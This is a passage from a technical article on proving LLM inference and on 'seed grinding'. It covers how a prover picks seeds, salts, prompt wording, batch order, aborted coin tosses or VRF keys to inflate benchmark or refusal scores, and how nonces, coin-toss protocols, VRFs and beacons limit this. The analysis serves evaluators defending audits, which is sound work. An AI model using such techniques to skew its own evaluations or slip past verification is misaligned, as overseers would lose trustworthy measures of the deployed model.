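An honest provider that serves a floating-point model therefore cannot prove most of its longer replies under the strict policy, even if it decodes greedily. It could serve the integer model instead, which is Solberg's approach. On two Qwen3 models, this lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other option is to accept tokens that score nearly as high as the top one.

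### Searching among acceptable replies

FlashProve's optional policy takes this second route, accepting deviations from the top token within configured limits. Ticong notes that acceptance does not establish how the text was produced. A simple version of such a policy would accept any token whose logit is within some distance of the highest. In the worked example, the logits of B, C and D are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 below A's. A limit of 1 would accept A and B, and a limit of 2 would also accept C.

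Such a rule gives the prover a choice at every position where more than one token passes. This must happen roughly as often as the mismatches reported above. Where the floating-point model and the integer model rank different tokens first, the rule has to accept the floating-point model's token, or honest replies would fail. It also accepts the integer model's token, which has the top score. A mismatch rate of 1% therefore gives about five such choices in a 500-token reply, and 2⁵ = 32 acceptable replies. At 6.8%, there are about 34 choices and some 17 billion acceptable replies. Many of these will differ only in wording, and the prover will not know in advance which choices matter. But it can follow both branches, compare the results, and take the one it wants without waiting for a lucky seed.

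A different token early in an answer can change the rest of it. Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a step-by-step style, while the 16-bit version did so in 92. The integer model's step-by-step answers were right 89.2% of the time and its direct answers 94.2%. Some of this gap may arise because the model uses the step-by-step style for harder questions. But if the style itself affects accuracy, a prover could raise the score by choosing how each answer begins.

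Limiting the number of deviations does not help much. If the rule allows one deviation in a 500-token reply, the prover can replace the top token with the runner-up at any of the 500 positions and let greedy decoding continue from there. This gives it up to 500 alternative replies.

When a provider samples, any rule based only on the prompt and the finished reply increases the number of drafts needed by the same factor for honest providers as for seed grinding. Let a be the probability that the rule accepts an honest sample. A prover must then generate K/a drafts on average to get K acceptable ones. If the rule accepts nearly all honest replies, a is close to 1 and seed grinding takes about as many drafts as before. If a is 1%, seed grinding takes a hundred times as many drafts, but an honest provider also needs a hundred attempts on average to get one reply it can prove, and would itself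 be selecting by redrawing until a reply passes.

### What a greedy score measures

Exact greedy decoding of the whole reply, including the stopping rule, avoids these problems, but the resulting score may be a poor measure of how well the model performs when people use it with sampling. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which need not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first leads to a wrong answer. Sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. If instead only the first way leads to the right answer, sampling succeeds 40% of the time and greedy decoding always does.

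Over many questions these differences may cancel, but they can also all go the same way. If a model begins a refusal with probability 0.6 on each of 200 dangerous requests and otherwise complies, it refuses all 200 under greedy decoding, while users who sample would get about 80 dangerous answers. The measured refusal rate is then 40 percentage points higher than the deployed model's, even though the developer hasn't cheated. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics benchmarks changed by up to 15% as they varied the temperature from 0 to 1, which suggests that the choice of decoding rule can affect results as much as a good deal of seed grinding.

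Greedy decoding can also make reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves. Once a passage has appeared two or three times, the most probable next token is often the one that continues the repetition. Suppose each token of a 50-token passage continues the loop with probability 0.95. A sampled run then has a 92% chance of leaving the loop during any one repetition, while a greedy run stays in it until it reaches the length limit. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its reasoning model R1, partly to prevent endless repetition, and Alibaba tells Qwen3 users not to use greedy decoding when the model reasons before answering. A greedy evaluation of such a model would test it under conditions that its developer advises against.

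An evaluator also cannot estimate a success rate from a single greedy answer. If a model produces a dangerous answer to some request 1% of the time, 300 independent samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. Greedy decoding would give the same answer all 300 times, most likely a harmless one. For a product with millions of users, an evaluation may need to detect behavior that occurs 1% of the time.

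A greedy score never varies between runs, so it has no prediction noise, but it is no more precise than the score from one sampled run. Each of the 200 questions still contributes a single 1 or 0, so with a score near 50%, the standard error for new questions of the same kind is 3.5 points in both cases. Averaging many sampled answers to each question removes the prediction noise, which is half of the variance under Wang's distribution, and lowers the standard error to 2.5 points.

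### When a reproducible score is enough

The main argument for greedy decoding is that anyone with the model, the prompts and the exact rule can recompute the score and must get the same number. This is an advantage over a sampled score with an unexplained seed, and for some purposes it is all a verifier needs. A content filter that outputs one of two labels may well run greedily in deployment, in which case the greedy score measures the filter as deployed. Reproducibility is also enough for checking that two services run the same model, since they must then agree on every token. Infobae's list of the uses Anthropic proposes for FlashProve includes two that don't depend on how often the model succeeds: confirming that the model an outside evaluator tested is the one the public gets, and detecting a compromised server.

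When every answer is a single token, a verifier can do better than greedy decoding without a seed. The model already computes the probability of each possible answer, so the prover can prove the probability of the correct one. The average of these probabilities over all questions is the expected score under sampling. This doesn't work for longer answers, because the probability of a correct answer is then a sum over every text that reaches it, and there are far too many to list.

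Even where a greedy score would be informative, a prover that knows the questions can compute it in advance, just as it can when everyone uses the seed 42, and commit to the system prompt wording that scores best. If a harmless change of wording reshuffles the greedy answers as much as a new seed would, trying 100 wordings gains as much as choosing among 100 runs. A verifier can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the prover has committed to its weights, prompts and settings. The questions in a public benchmark are already known, so something else has to be unpredictable. With sampling, that can be a seed that nobody knows until after the commitment, but greedy decoding does not use a seed.

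## Is it enough for the prover to commit to a seed?

The simplest way to fix a seed in advance is for the developer to draw one, commit to it, run the evaluation, and prove that every answer follows from the committed seed. The developer can't switch seeds after committing, but it can first run the evaluation in private under a thousand seeds, commit to the one with the highest score, and present that run as the evaluation. In the example with 200 questions and σ = 3.5 points, this raises the score by about 11.5 points, as much as it would without the commitment.

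If the rules allow a separate seed for each question, the developer can test seeds question by question and gain far more than if it had to commit to one seed for the whole evaluation. With a single seed, it can still try several full runs and choose the best. To restrict this further, the rules must make the developer commit while it still doesn't know something that affects the answers, such as the questions or another input to the seed.

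### Questions that the prover has not seen

As with greedy decoding, an evaluator can keep new questions secret until the developer has committed to its weights and settings, which now include the seed. A seed that did well on old questions then has no advantage on the new ones, as long as each question gets its own random numbers. The sampler that Rinberg and colleagues describe does not guarantee this, because it hashes only the seed and the position in the text. If an evaluation uses one seed throughout, the first token of every answer depends on the same number u₁.

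Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.6 on each of 200 dangerous requests, and the refusing token occupies about the same interval of u each time. With a shared u₁, the model refuses nearly all the requests or nearly none. A developer needs fewer than two tries on average to find a seed under which it refuses them all, and that seed will also produce refusals on requests nobody has written yet. Hashing the text of each question together with the seed prevents this.

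Keeping the selection of questions secret while making the pool public reduces the gain from seed grinding but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 questions at random from a public pool of 1,000, and the model answers each question correctly half the time. The developer can still look for a seed that does well on the whole pool. The score on the pool has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 seeds scores about 5.1 points above the mean, and the developer can expect the same gain on whichever 200 questions the evaluator draws. Compared with knowing the 200 questions in advance, the gain is a little less than half as large, and searching the same number of seeds takes five times as much computation.

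### Seeds computed from the statement

For a public benchmark, whose questions are known, one idea is to let nobody pick the seed and to compute it as a hash of the statement itself, that is, of the model commitment, the prompt and the settings. Every reader can recompute such a seed, and no one can choose the digest directly. However, the developer can choose what goes into the hash:

1. It commits to its weights with a random salt, which a closed model needs in any case.
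2. It hashes this commitment with each question and the settings, and so obtains the seeds that the rule prescribes.
3. It runs the evaluation under these seeds and notes the score.
4. It draws a new salt, which changes the commitment and therefore every seed, and repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as it likes.
5. It publishes the commitment with the best salt and proves the run that belongs to it.

The weights are the same in every try, and a reader who recomputes the seeds will find them correct.

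Removing the salt does not prevent grinding. The weight commitment in Solberg's system has no salt, because the system serves models whose weights are public. But a developer can still get a different commitment by raising one of 32 billion integer weights by 1, which will rarely affect the answers. The developer has to try such changes before releasing the model, because afterwards anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights.

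The prompt gives the developer even more options to choose from. A template with 20 line breaks, each of which could be single or double, has about a million versions. Solberg hashes the prompt's tokens, not its characters, so a spacing change matters only if it changes the tokens, but many usually do. If every question must use the same template, the developer can only select among whole runs, as with the salt, but a developer who may format each question separately can also select separately for each question.

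The order of the prompts can matter too. Solberg's system can prove several answers in one batch, with a seed derived from a hash of all the prompts in sequence. Four prompts have 24 possible orders, and each order gives new random numbers for all four answers. If the model answers each prompt correctly half the time, at least one of the 24 orders has a 79% chance of producing four correct answers. A developer that knows all the other inputs and picks the best order for each batch would score about 95% on average, after generating 24 times as many answers as an honest run.

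In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured this kind of attack on a different seed, which selects the parts of a computation that the prover must prove. Their system divides the model's computation into chunks, has the prover commit to the values passed between them, and then proves only a sample of the chunks. In its simplest configuration, a hash of the prover's own commitments determines the sample. Lim and Yong falsified one set of these values in a run of GPT-2. This made two chunks wrong, out of 25 eligible for sampling. A random sample of ten should include at least one of the two 65% of the time. The cheating prover committed to new false values until the sample missed both, which took three attempts on average over 200 trials and never more than 16, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a laptop. Grinding a token seed takes longer because the model has to generate a new answer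 each time. In both cases, though the prover can't predict the hash of its data, it can see the hash before deciding whether to use the data.

A hash of the statement is safe when outsiders have fixed every input. For example, an evaluation of somebody else's open model, with official prompts in an official order and standard settings, leaves the prover nothing to vary. But a developer evaluating its own new model can always vary at least the weights.

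### A nonce from the verifier

The remedy is for the developer to fix every input before the verifier adds one that the developer could not have known. The developer publishes a single digest that covers the weight commitment with its salt, the questions in order, the template and any system prompt, the sampling and stopping rules, the division into batches, and the number of answers per question. The verifier draws a nonce and sends it only after the digest is published. If the developer changes anything the digest covers, it needs a new nonce.

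Solberg's formula for the seed has a place for such a nonce:

r = SHA256("seed" ‖ client nonce ‖ weight commitment ‖ SHA256(prompt) ‖ policy)

Here ‖ joins strings end to end, and the policy consists of the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. Only the nonce must be unpredictable, and the other inputs tie the random numbers to one request.

| Input | Without it | If the developer can still change it after learning the nonce |
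|---|---|---|
| The label "seed" | A hash that the system computes for another purpose could coincide with the seed | Not possible, since the protocol fixes the label |
| Client nonce | The server can compute seeds and test answers before any request arrives | It can try one nonce after another |
| Weight commitment | Different models use the same random numbers under one nonce | It gets new seeds for the whole evaluation by changing a weight or a salt |
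| Prompt hash | Different questions use the same random numbers under one nonce | It gets a new seed for a single question by changing the wording or spacing |
| Policy | Different settings use the same random numbers under one nonce | It gets new seeds for the whole evaluation by changing, for example, the maximum length |

An input must be fixed whether or not it is hashed into the seed. Solberg's integer model also depends on lookup tables and scaling constants, which the statement covers with a separate digest outside the seed. A server that could choose these tables might adjust an entry until the answers improved, without changing the seed. Solberg therefore requires the verifier to take both this digest and the weight commitment from a public registry, never from the server. The client also converts its own text into tokens and must receive any system prompt that the server adds, because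 otherwise the server could vary a hidden prefix.

By contrast, Solberg's format reserves a 256-bit salt that the prover may choose freely. The salt affects the random challenges used to check the proof but not the token seed, so changing it does not change the answer.

In some audits, the verifier already waits until the prover has published a commitment before drawing which parts of the computation to check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) uses this order. The prover knows how likely each part is to be drawn, but not which parts will be. When the selection depended only on known scores, with no randomness, a prover could make its changes in parts that would not be checked. The verifier missed all of these changes, though few of them affected the output. At the most random setting, it missed about 20% of the attempted attacks.

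A nonce works well between a client and a server because their interests differ. But a developer that runs its own model on a benchmark and publishes the proof is both client and server. It can draw a thousand nonces, run the evaluation under each, and publish the best result with a valid proof.

Third parties therefore need evidence that someone other than the developer drew the nonce, and did so after the developer had committed. Lim and Yong likewise say that a later verifier of their audits needs authenticated evidence of the exchange. An outside evaluator could provide this evidence by signing a record of the developer's digest, the nonce and the time. The signature would show who issued the nonce and for which digest. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator drew the nonce at random and issued only one.

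The evaluator must also accept only one digest. A developer could otherwise register fifty that differ only in the salt, wait for the nonce, and prove the run with the best score. Lim and Yong's protocol calls for a service that records a single commitment per request before the challenge exists, and that ties any retry to the original request. Their software does not include this service, and they leave it to whoever deploys the system. (Both work for TrueOpen, which is developing an inference network that is meant to use the protocol.)

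### Tossing a coin for the seed

A nonce protects readers from the developer, but if the weights are public, a hostile verifier can run the model under many nonces and send the one that produces the worst answers. In a fair procedure, both sides contribute randomness, and each fixes its contribution before seeing the other's.

Manuel Blum solved this problem in 1982 for two people who want to toss a coin by telephone. Applied to a seed, the method works as follows:

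1. The prover draws a random string s_P and sends a commitment to it, along with the digest of its weights, questions and settings.
2. The verifier draws a random string s_V and sends it.
3. The prover reveals s_P, and both sides compute the seed as a hash of s_P, s_V and the digest.

The prover has to fix s_P before it sees s_V, and the verifier has to choose s_V without knowing s_P, because the commitment hides it. The seed is therefore random as long as at least one party is honest.

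But the prover learns the seed first, because after step 2 it holds both strings and the verifier holds only one. The prover can then run the evaluation, look at the score, and claim that its server crashed before step 3.

Suppose the two sides toss for a single bit, the prover wants a 1, and the verifier agrees to start again after one failure. If the first toss gives a 1, which happens with probability 1/2, the prover reveals its string. Otherwise it aborts, and the second toss gives a 1 with probability 1/2, so the prover gets a 1 three times out of four. In general, allowing one restart raises the probability of the prover's preferred outcome from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so a model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time can appear to do so 51% of the time.

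How much this affects a score depends on what one toss covers. If each of 200 questions has its own toss and the prover may abort each toss once, a true score of 50% becomes 75%. If a single toss covers the whole evaluation, the prover keeps the first score when it is above average and otherwise accepts the score of a second run. On average this gains 0.40 standard deviations, or 1.4 points when σ is 3.5. Choosing the better of two finished runs would gain 2.0 points, but the prover has to give up the first run before it sees the second.

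A prover who aborts after an unfavorable toss still gets a second chance at a 1, even if the verifier refuses to start again and replaces the missing bit with a random one of its own. As Moran, Naor and Segev explain in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Blum's method guarantees an unbiased result only if the cheating party does not quit early. The method is adequate where the honest party may stop and declare the other a cheat, but not where the honest party must always end up with a bit.

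### Cleve's bound

Better protocols can reduce the advantage of quitting, but they can't eliminate it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered every protocol in which two parties exchange messages for m rounds and an honest party always outputs a bit, even if the other one quits. If the two bits always agree when both parties are honest, one of the parties has a cheating strategy that moves the probability of the other's bit at least

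1/(8m + 2)

away from one half. The cheater needs no unusual computing power and doesn't have to break the commitment. It follows the protocol honestly up to some point and then decides whether to quit.

The proof uses each party's fallback bit, which is the bit it would output if the other party quit at a given moment. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so if each is fair they agree half the time. After the last message they always agree. The probability of agreement therefore has to rise by one half over 2m messages, or an average of 1/(4m) per message. A cheater can exploit this rise by computing its own fallback bit at some point in the protocol. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends one more message, which makes the other party's fallback bit more likely to match, and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once. Cleve averages the effects of 4m + 1 strategies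 of this kind and shows that at least one must reach the bound.

Cleve's bound for a two-round protocol such as Blum's toss is 5.6 percentage points, and the prover in the example gained 25. Repeating the toss and taking the majority brings the gain closer to the bound. With 101 tosses, a party that quits can replace only one unfavorable result with a random one, which rarely changes the majority, so the gain falls to about 4 points. Moran and colleagues do much better with a protocol that reveals the true result in a round neither party knows in advance. Before that round, each party sees random bits unrelated to the other's, so a party that quits because it dislikes a bit usually quits too early to affect the result. For 101 rounds, their formula gives a bias of about 0.25 points, apart from a constant that they do not specify, and Cleve's bound is 0.12.

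The bound applies to seeds as well as single bits. If two parties could always produce an unbiased 256-bit seed even when one quits, they could use its first bit as a fair coin, which Cleve proved impossible. Moran and colleagues' construction also covers longer strings, and 500 rounds would limit the effect of quitting on the seed to roughly 0.1 percentage points, again ignoring a constant. This is small enough for any evaluation, but an evaluator has simpler options.

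One way to reduce the bias is to add a party. Cleve notes that the bias can be made negligible when fewer than half of the participants cheat. With two independent evaluators and one developer, the evaluators could hold shares of the developer's string from the start and reconstruct it together if the developer failed to reveal it.

Another defense is a deadline. Quitting helps the prover only if it can tell whether the result is unfavorable, and a full evaluation takes minutes or hours. If the prover has to reveal s_P within a second of receiving s_V, it must decide whether to quit knowing almost nothing about the score. (In a test of refusals, it might still have time to compute the first token of many answers, which could be enough to predict the score.) Once the prover reveals s_P, the seed is public and the prover can withhold only the answers. If the model is open, anyone can then compute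 the missing answers from the seed. If it is closed, outsiders will know only that a run with this seed should exist, provided someone has kept a record of the toss.

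## What does a verifiable random function add, and how can it still be biased?

In Blum's coin toss, the prover commits to a random string and later reveals it, so every new seed needs a new string and a new commitment. A verifiable random function (VRF) lets the prover publish one key and derive any number of seeds from it. Each seed comes with a proof that it is the right one, and revealing one seed does not reveal the next.

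Micali, Rabin and Vadhan introduced VRFs in 1999. A VRF consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret key and a public key. Evaluation takes the secret key and an input, and returns an output and a proof. Verification takes the public key, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues (2025), in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, state the properties that these algorithms must have:

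- *Provability*, which they call correctness: verification accepts every output and proof that the evaluation algorithm produces.
- *Uniqueness:* no public key and input have accepted proofs for two different outputs. This includes public keys that the key generation algorithm would never produce.
- *Pseudorandomness:* without the secret key or the proof, nobody can feasibly tell an output from a random value. In the formal test, a referee generates the keys, and an adversary may request outputs and proofs for inputs of its choice. The adversary then names a new input, receives either the true output or a random value, and must guess which it is.

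### From an input to an output

RFC 9381, the IETF's *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (2023), specifies a VRF based on elliptic curves. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes technical specifications for the internet.) An elliptic curve is a set of points that one can add together. It is easy to compute xB, the sum of x copies of a point B, but nobody can feasibly recover x from B and xB. The prover's secret key is a number x, and its public key is the point Y = xB, where B is a fixed point that everyone uses. In the final draft of the specification, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues (2022), the prover then processes an input as follows:

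1. It hashes the input to a point H on the curve. One method adds a counter to the input, hashes the two together, and raises the counter until the digest encodes a valid point. This takes about two attempts on average.
2. It multiplies H by the secret key, which gives Γ = xH.
3. It proves that the same x leads from B to Y and from H to Γ. For this it picks a number k, hashes Y, H, Γ, kB and kH to get a challenge c, and computes s = k + cx, modulo the order of B.
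4. It publishes Γ, c and s as the proof. The output is a hash of Γ, multiplied beforehand by a small constant that depends on the curve.

The hash in step 1 must give a point H for which nobody knows the number h with H = hB. Anyone who knew h could compute Γ as hY without the secret key.

The verifier recomputes H, calculates U = sB − cY and V = sH − cΓ, and checks that hashing Y, H, Γ, U and V gives c. For an honest prover, U = (k + cx)B − cxB = kB, and similarly V = kH, so the hash equals c.

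Suppose a cheating prover wants a different output and uses Γ′ = x′H, with x′ different from x. It has to choose U = aB and V = bH before it can compute c. The proof passes only if s equals both a + cx and b + cx′, which is possible for only one value of c. If c has 128 bits, each attempt succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸. Cryptographers can rule out this kind of grinding by making the challenge long enough.

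An honest prover could use a different k and get a different c and s, but Γ would stay the same. An input can therefore have many valid proofs but only one output. A program that hashed the whole proof instead of only Γ would lose this property, because the prover could change the output by changing k.

Omitting Y from the challenge hash can also break the VRF's uniqueness. If H doesn't depend on Y either, the prover can choose U, V and Γ′ first, compute c and then s, and finally solve U = sB − cY for a public key Y under which the false proof passes. The prover would also know the secret key for that Y, so it could prove the true output as well and choose between the two. Mistakes of this general kind occur in practice. NCC Group's *Rigging the Vote* (2023) describes an implementation oversight that broke a VRF's uniqueness and could let an attacker rig the selection of a blockchain's voting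 committee.

### One seed for each question

To sample tokens with a VRF, the prover registers its public key and uses each question's identifier as the VRF input. The output is the seed for that question. The verifier checks two proofs. The VRF proof shows that the seed is correct, and the proof of inference shows that the committed model produces the answer from this seed. Because the VRF output is unique, the prover cannot present a second seed for the same question under the same key.

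An ordinary digital signature would not be enough. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so a signer can sign the same message fifty times and get fifty different valid signatures. If the seed were a hash of the signature on the question's identifier, the prover could choose among fifty seeds. In some schemes, the signer is supposed to compute the random number from the key and the message, but a verifier usually can't check whether the signer did.

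The same specification includes a VRF that hashes an RSA signature. An RSA signature on m is a number s with sᵉ = m modulo n, and for a properly generated key there is exactly one such s. But the prover generates the key, and could choose one that allows several signatures on the same m. In a toy example with n = 91 and e = 3, the number 1 has nine cube roots modulo 91, so the prover would have nine valid signatures and nine seeds. Goldberg and colleagues say the RSA version guarantees uniqueness only for honestly generated keys, and they forbid its use where an adversary might choose the key. Their elliptic-curve version guarantees uniqueness for any key.

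A prover could also commit to a single master seed and hash it with each question's identifier to get a seed for that question. But to let the verifier check one of these seeds, the prover would have to either reveal the master seed, which exposes the seeds for all future questions, or use a zero-knowledge proof. With a VRF, the prover can use the same key for many questions and prove each seed without revealing later ones.

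The VRF also protects the prover from a hostile verifier that searches for a harmful nonce. If the nonce is an input to the prover's VRF, the verifier cannot compute the seed and so cannot tell which nonce would do the most damage. The registered key replaces the prover's secret string in the coin toss.

Some systems for checking inference already use VRFs, but often for purposes other than choosing the sampling seed. *VeriLLM* uses them to select which machines do the work and which internal values others will check, so that the scheduler can't bias the audit.

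### Why a provider might hide its seeds

A VRF keeps a seed secret only until the prover reveals it. A provider with a closed model may want to keep the seed secret afterwards too, because anyone who knows a random number and the token it produced learns something about the model's probabilities. In the worked example with four tokens, u was 0.62 and the output was B. This shows that A's probability is at most 0.62 and that the combined probability of A and B is more than 0.62.

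Suppose an outsider sends the same prompt 10,000 times and learns the first u each time. The boundary between A and B lies between the highest u that gave A and the lowest u that gave B, which are on average 0.0002 apart. Without the u values, the outsider would have to estimate the probability of A by counting how often it appears, with a standard error of about 0.005. Reducing that error to 0.0002 would take about six million replies.

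A client that can influence u needs far fewer replies. If the seed is a public hash that includes the client's nonce, the client can try nonces on its own computer until one gives a u near the middle of the interval that must contain the boundary. Each reply then roughly halves the interval, and about 20 replies locate the boundary to within a millionth. In a system for public weights, such as Solberg's, the client learns nothing new from this.

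The Gumbel-max trick leaks more information per token. The chosen token must have the highest score after the noise is added, so an outsider who knows all the noise learns one inequality for every other token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each output token reveals 151,935 inequalities.

### A secret key inside the proof

In FlashProve-Next, Song keeps the random numbers secret permanently. The provider draws a secret 256-bit sampling key and includes a commitment to it in the public model identifier. A pseudorandom function (PRF) turns this key and the details of the request into sampling noise. A PRF is like a VRF without the public proof. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, but outsiders can't check them. Without revealing the key or the noise to the verifier, the zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that the key matches the commitment, that the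 noise was computed from this key, and that the sampled token follows from the noise.

The commitment binds the provider to one key and the PRF is deterministic, so each set of inputs has only one possible noise. A VRF provides the same kind of uniqueness. Carnemolla and colleagues describe two VRFs with much the same structure, in which the owner commits to a PRF key and then proves that an output is correct for that key.

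Computing noise inside a proof takes a lot of work, so Song reduces how much noise each token needs. The sampling rule divides the vocabulary of 151,936 tokens into 4,748 buckets of 32. It adds noise to the logarithm of each bucket's total probability and picks the bucket with the highest sum. It then uses one more random number to pick a token within that bucket from the running totals of the token probabilities. One PRF call provides the noise for 16 buckets, so the proof needs 298 calls for each token it checks. Separate noise for every token would take about 56 times as much of this work.

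Song notes that a leaked sampling key would let outsiders predict future noise and derive constraints on the model's logits from every known response. A leak would not help a provider prove false statements, because the security analysis already assumes that a cheating provider knows all the secrets. Seed grinding is hard to prevent because the provider, who wants to choose the random numbers, has the key that hides them from everyone else.

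### Trying many keys

The owner of a VRF key can compute the output for any input, so, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, outputs never look random to someone who holds the secret key. If the question identifiers are public, the prover can grind keys before it registers one. For example, it can generate 1,000 keys, run the evaluation under the seeds that each key gives, and register the key with the highest score. In the example with 200 questions and σ = 3.5 points, this gains about 11.5 points, as much as grinding 1,000 seeds directly. Every key in this attack is honestly generated and gives exactly one seed per question.

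FlashProve-Next has the same weakness if a developer evaluates its own model. The sampling key is in a small part of the commitment that the provider can replace without committing to the weights again. Song's design requires a new setup proof after such a change, and generating one took about an hour on a consumer GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But a developer grinding keys needs the setup proof only for the key it keeps. The design also requires a new key for each new model identifier, so replacing a key would not look unusual.

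Even with a fixed key, the prover can get new seeds if it controls any part of the input. It could rename a question or add a retry number, much as it could vary the data behind a hashed seed. In FlashProve-Next, the prover can redraw the server nonce, which is part of the PRF's input. Song explicitly leaves this attack out of scope.

The server nonce is still useful because it changes the noise on every request. Without it, a client could reuse its own nonce to keep the noise fixed, make small changes to the prompt, and learn about the logits by watching when the output switches to another token. Hashing the entire request into the PRF's input instead would also give each prompt its own noise, and it would leave the provider nothing to redraw. A client that repeated an identical request would get the same noise and learn little, although rounding differences could still reveal a near tie.

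The provider sends its nonce at the start of the reply, so to choose among several full drafts it must finish them all before sending anything. A client waiting for the first word might notice the delay, but when a developer runs an evaluation by itself, there is no client to notice it.

### Keys that skew their outputs

Trying many honest keys works only if the prover knows the inputs before registering a key. If the input includes a value that becomes known after registration, the prover might instead register a malformed key for which the seed doesn't depend on that value. In the elliptic-curve construction, the secret key x = 0 makes Γ the zero point of the curve for every input, so every question has the same seed and the prover knows it in advance.

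The standard definition of pseudorandomness does not exclude such keys, because its test uses only honestly generated keys. Giunta and Stewart (2024) address this problem for blockchains in which the participant with the lowest output on a public random input wins the right to add the next block. Participants typically generate their own keys, so one who can craft a key with mostly low outputs wins more than its fair share of blocks.

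Less obvious keys can also have this effect. In a simplified version of one family of VRFs, the secret key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, and the input is a string of n bits. To evaluate the function, the owner multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ for which bit i is 1, then multiplies a fixed curve point by the result. Carnemolla and colleagues attack it by choosing a random number α and setting each aᵢ to αⁱ. The output then depends only on the sum of the positions where the input has a 1. With 256 bits, this sum has only 32,897 possible values, and the most common one occurs for about one input in 3,000. The owner can predict an output in advance and be right about one time in 3,000, when the chance should be essentially zero.

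A verifier could recognize this pattern in the public key, but Carnemolla and colleagues also give a version with randomly chosen exponents. They show that, for one well-known VRF, no efficient check can stop this version and still accept honest keys at a reasonable rate. The result depends on a new cryptographic assumption, which they prove only in an idealized model of the underlying groups.

### What an unbiasable VRF guarantees

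The simplest definition of protection against such keys, weak unbiasability, rules out this kind of prediction. The adversary names a public key and an output, and then receives a random input. The VRF is weakly unbiasable if the named output is correct at most negligibly more often than a random guess. The definition still permits a key whose outputs all begin with a 0, because nobody could guess the remaining 255 bits. It also permits two keys with related outputs.

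Giunta and Stewart's stronger definition, which Carnemolla and colleagues restate, covers both cases. The adversary chooses any number of different public keys and a condition on their outputs. It then receives random inputs and computes the keys' outputs on them. The VRF is unbiasable if these outputs meet the condition at most negligibly more often than truly random values would.

The adversary might also refuse to reveal some outputs, so the definition allows only monotone conditions, meaning those that withholding an output can never make more likely to hold. "At least 120 of the 200 answers are correct" is monotone if a missing answer counts as wrong. If the model answers each question correctly half the time, a run with truly random seeds has about a 1 in 350 chance of meeting this condition. With an unbiasable VRF and unpredictable inputs, a prover that has already fixed its model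 and settings can't noticeably raise that probability, however it generates its key.

If the evaluation instead leaves missing answers out of the total, the condition isn't monotone and the guarantee doesn't apply. A prover with 100 correct answers could withhold 34 wrong ones and report a score of 60%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of keys. A developer who registers ten keys gets ten fair draws, so the chance that at least one reaches 120 correct answers rises to about one in 35. An evaluation should therefore accept only one key from each developer.

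A VRF that never maps two inputs to the same output, and has as many possible outputs as inputs, meets an intermediate definition almost automatically. Under any key, it only rearranges the possible values, so a random input gives a random output. The definition requires separate random inputs for each key, because two keys could give related outputs on the same input. This definition would be enough for an evaluation with one key and fresh random inputs.

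Giunta and Stewart proved that two constructions achieve full unbiasability. The first hashes a salt together with the output of a simpler function whose values are unique and unpredictable. Its proof uses the common idealization that the hash function is perfectly random. The second converts any VRF into an unbiasable one without this idealization, but it needs two evaluations of the original VRF and several further operations. Brandt (2025), in *Unbiasable Verifiable Random Functions from Generic Assumptions*, gives a simpler conversion that needs only one evaluation and may also resist quantum computers.

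Carnemolla and colleagues examined 20 existing VRFs and found that, without such a conversion or an idealized hash, none is fully unbiasable and 13 fail even the weak definition. The two that commit to a PRF key fail the full definition because an owner can commit to the same key twice, producing two public keys that look unrelated but give identical outputs. A design like Song's could have the same problem if an evaluator counted runs under two commitments as independent, unless the PRF's input also included the commitment.

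The elliptic-curve VRF in RFC 9381 was not among the 20. It hashes Γ to get its output, and its security analysis uses the idealized hash. An optional check in the specification rejects degenerate public keys, such as the one for x = 0. Goldberg and colleagues claim that, with this check, an output looks random however the owner generated the key, provided the input was unpredictable. An evaluation should therefore require the check.

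### When the prover must register its key

All these guarantees assume that the adversary chooses its key before it learns the input. The prover must therefore register its key, along with its commitments to the weights, questions and settings, before an outside value becomes known. The VRF's input for each question then combines this value with the question's identifier. If the prover registers its key after the value is known, it can try many keys as before. If there is no outside value, it already knows every seed when it registers.

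The outside value must also be drawn from a large enough set. If it is a number from 1 to 10, the prover can run the evaluation under all ten values for each of 1,000 keys and register the key with the best average. This takes 10,000 runs and still gains about 3.6 points in the example. If there are 2¹²⁸ possible values, the prover can test only a negligible fraction of them.

New questions that the evaluator kept secret can provide this unpredictability if the VRF's input includes their full text. For a public benchmark, the unpredictable value can be a nonce from the verifier or the output of a public beacon. The prover must not be able to influence this value.

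If the seeds can be public, a VRF may not be worth using. Hashing the outside value together with the prover's earlier commitment and the question's identifier gives a seed that anyone can check, with no key to grind. A VRF is useful when the seeds must stay secret until the prover answers, for example because a hostile verifier could otherwise search for a harmful nonce. If the seeds must also stay secret afterwards, the prover needs a committed key inside a zero-knowledge proof.

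## When does a public beacon give a seed that nobody chose?

A public beacon publishes fresh random values at set times and keeps the old ones available. It can therefore supply the outside value that a developer must not know when it commits to its model. Readers then don't have to trust an evaluator's claim that it drew a nonce at random for this developer, but they must trust the beacon's operator and need evidence that the developer committed before the beacon published the value.

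### The order of events

Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describe a procedure for random sampling that anyone can check afterwards. One of their examples is choosing which polling places to audit after an election. Applied to an evaluation, the procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes a statement that fixes everything it would have to fix before receiving a verifier's nonce, from the weights to the number of answers per question, and also the grader.
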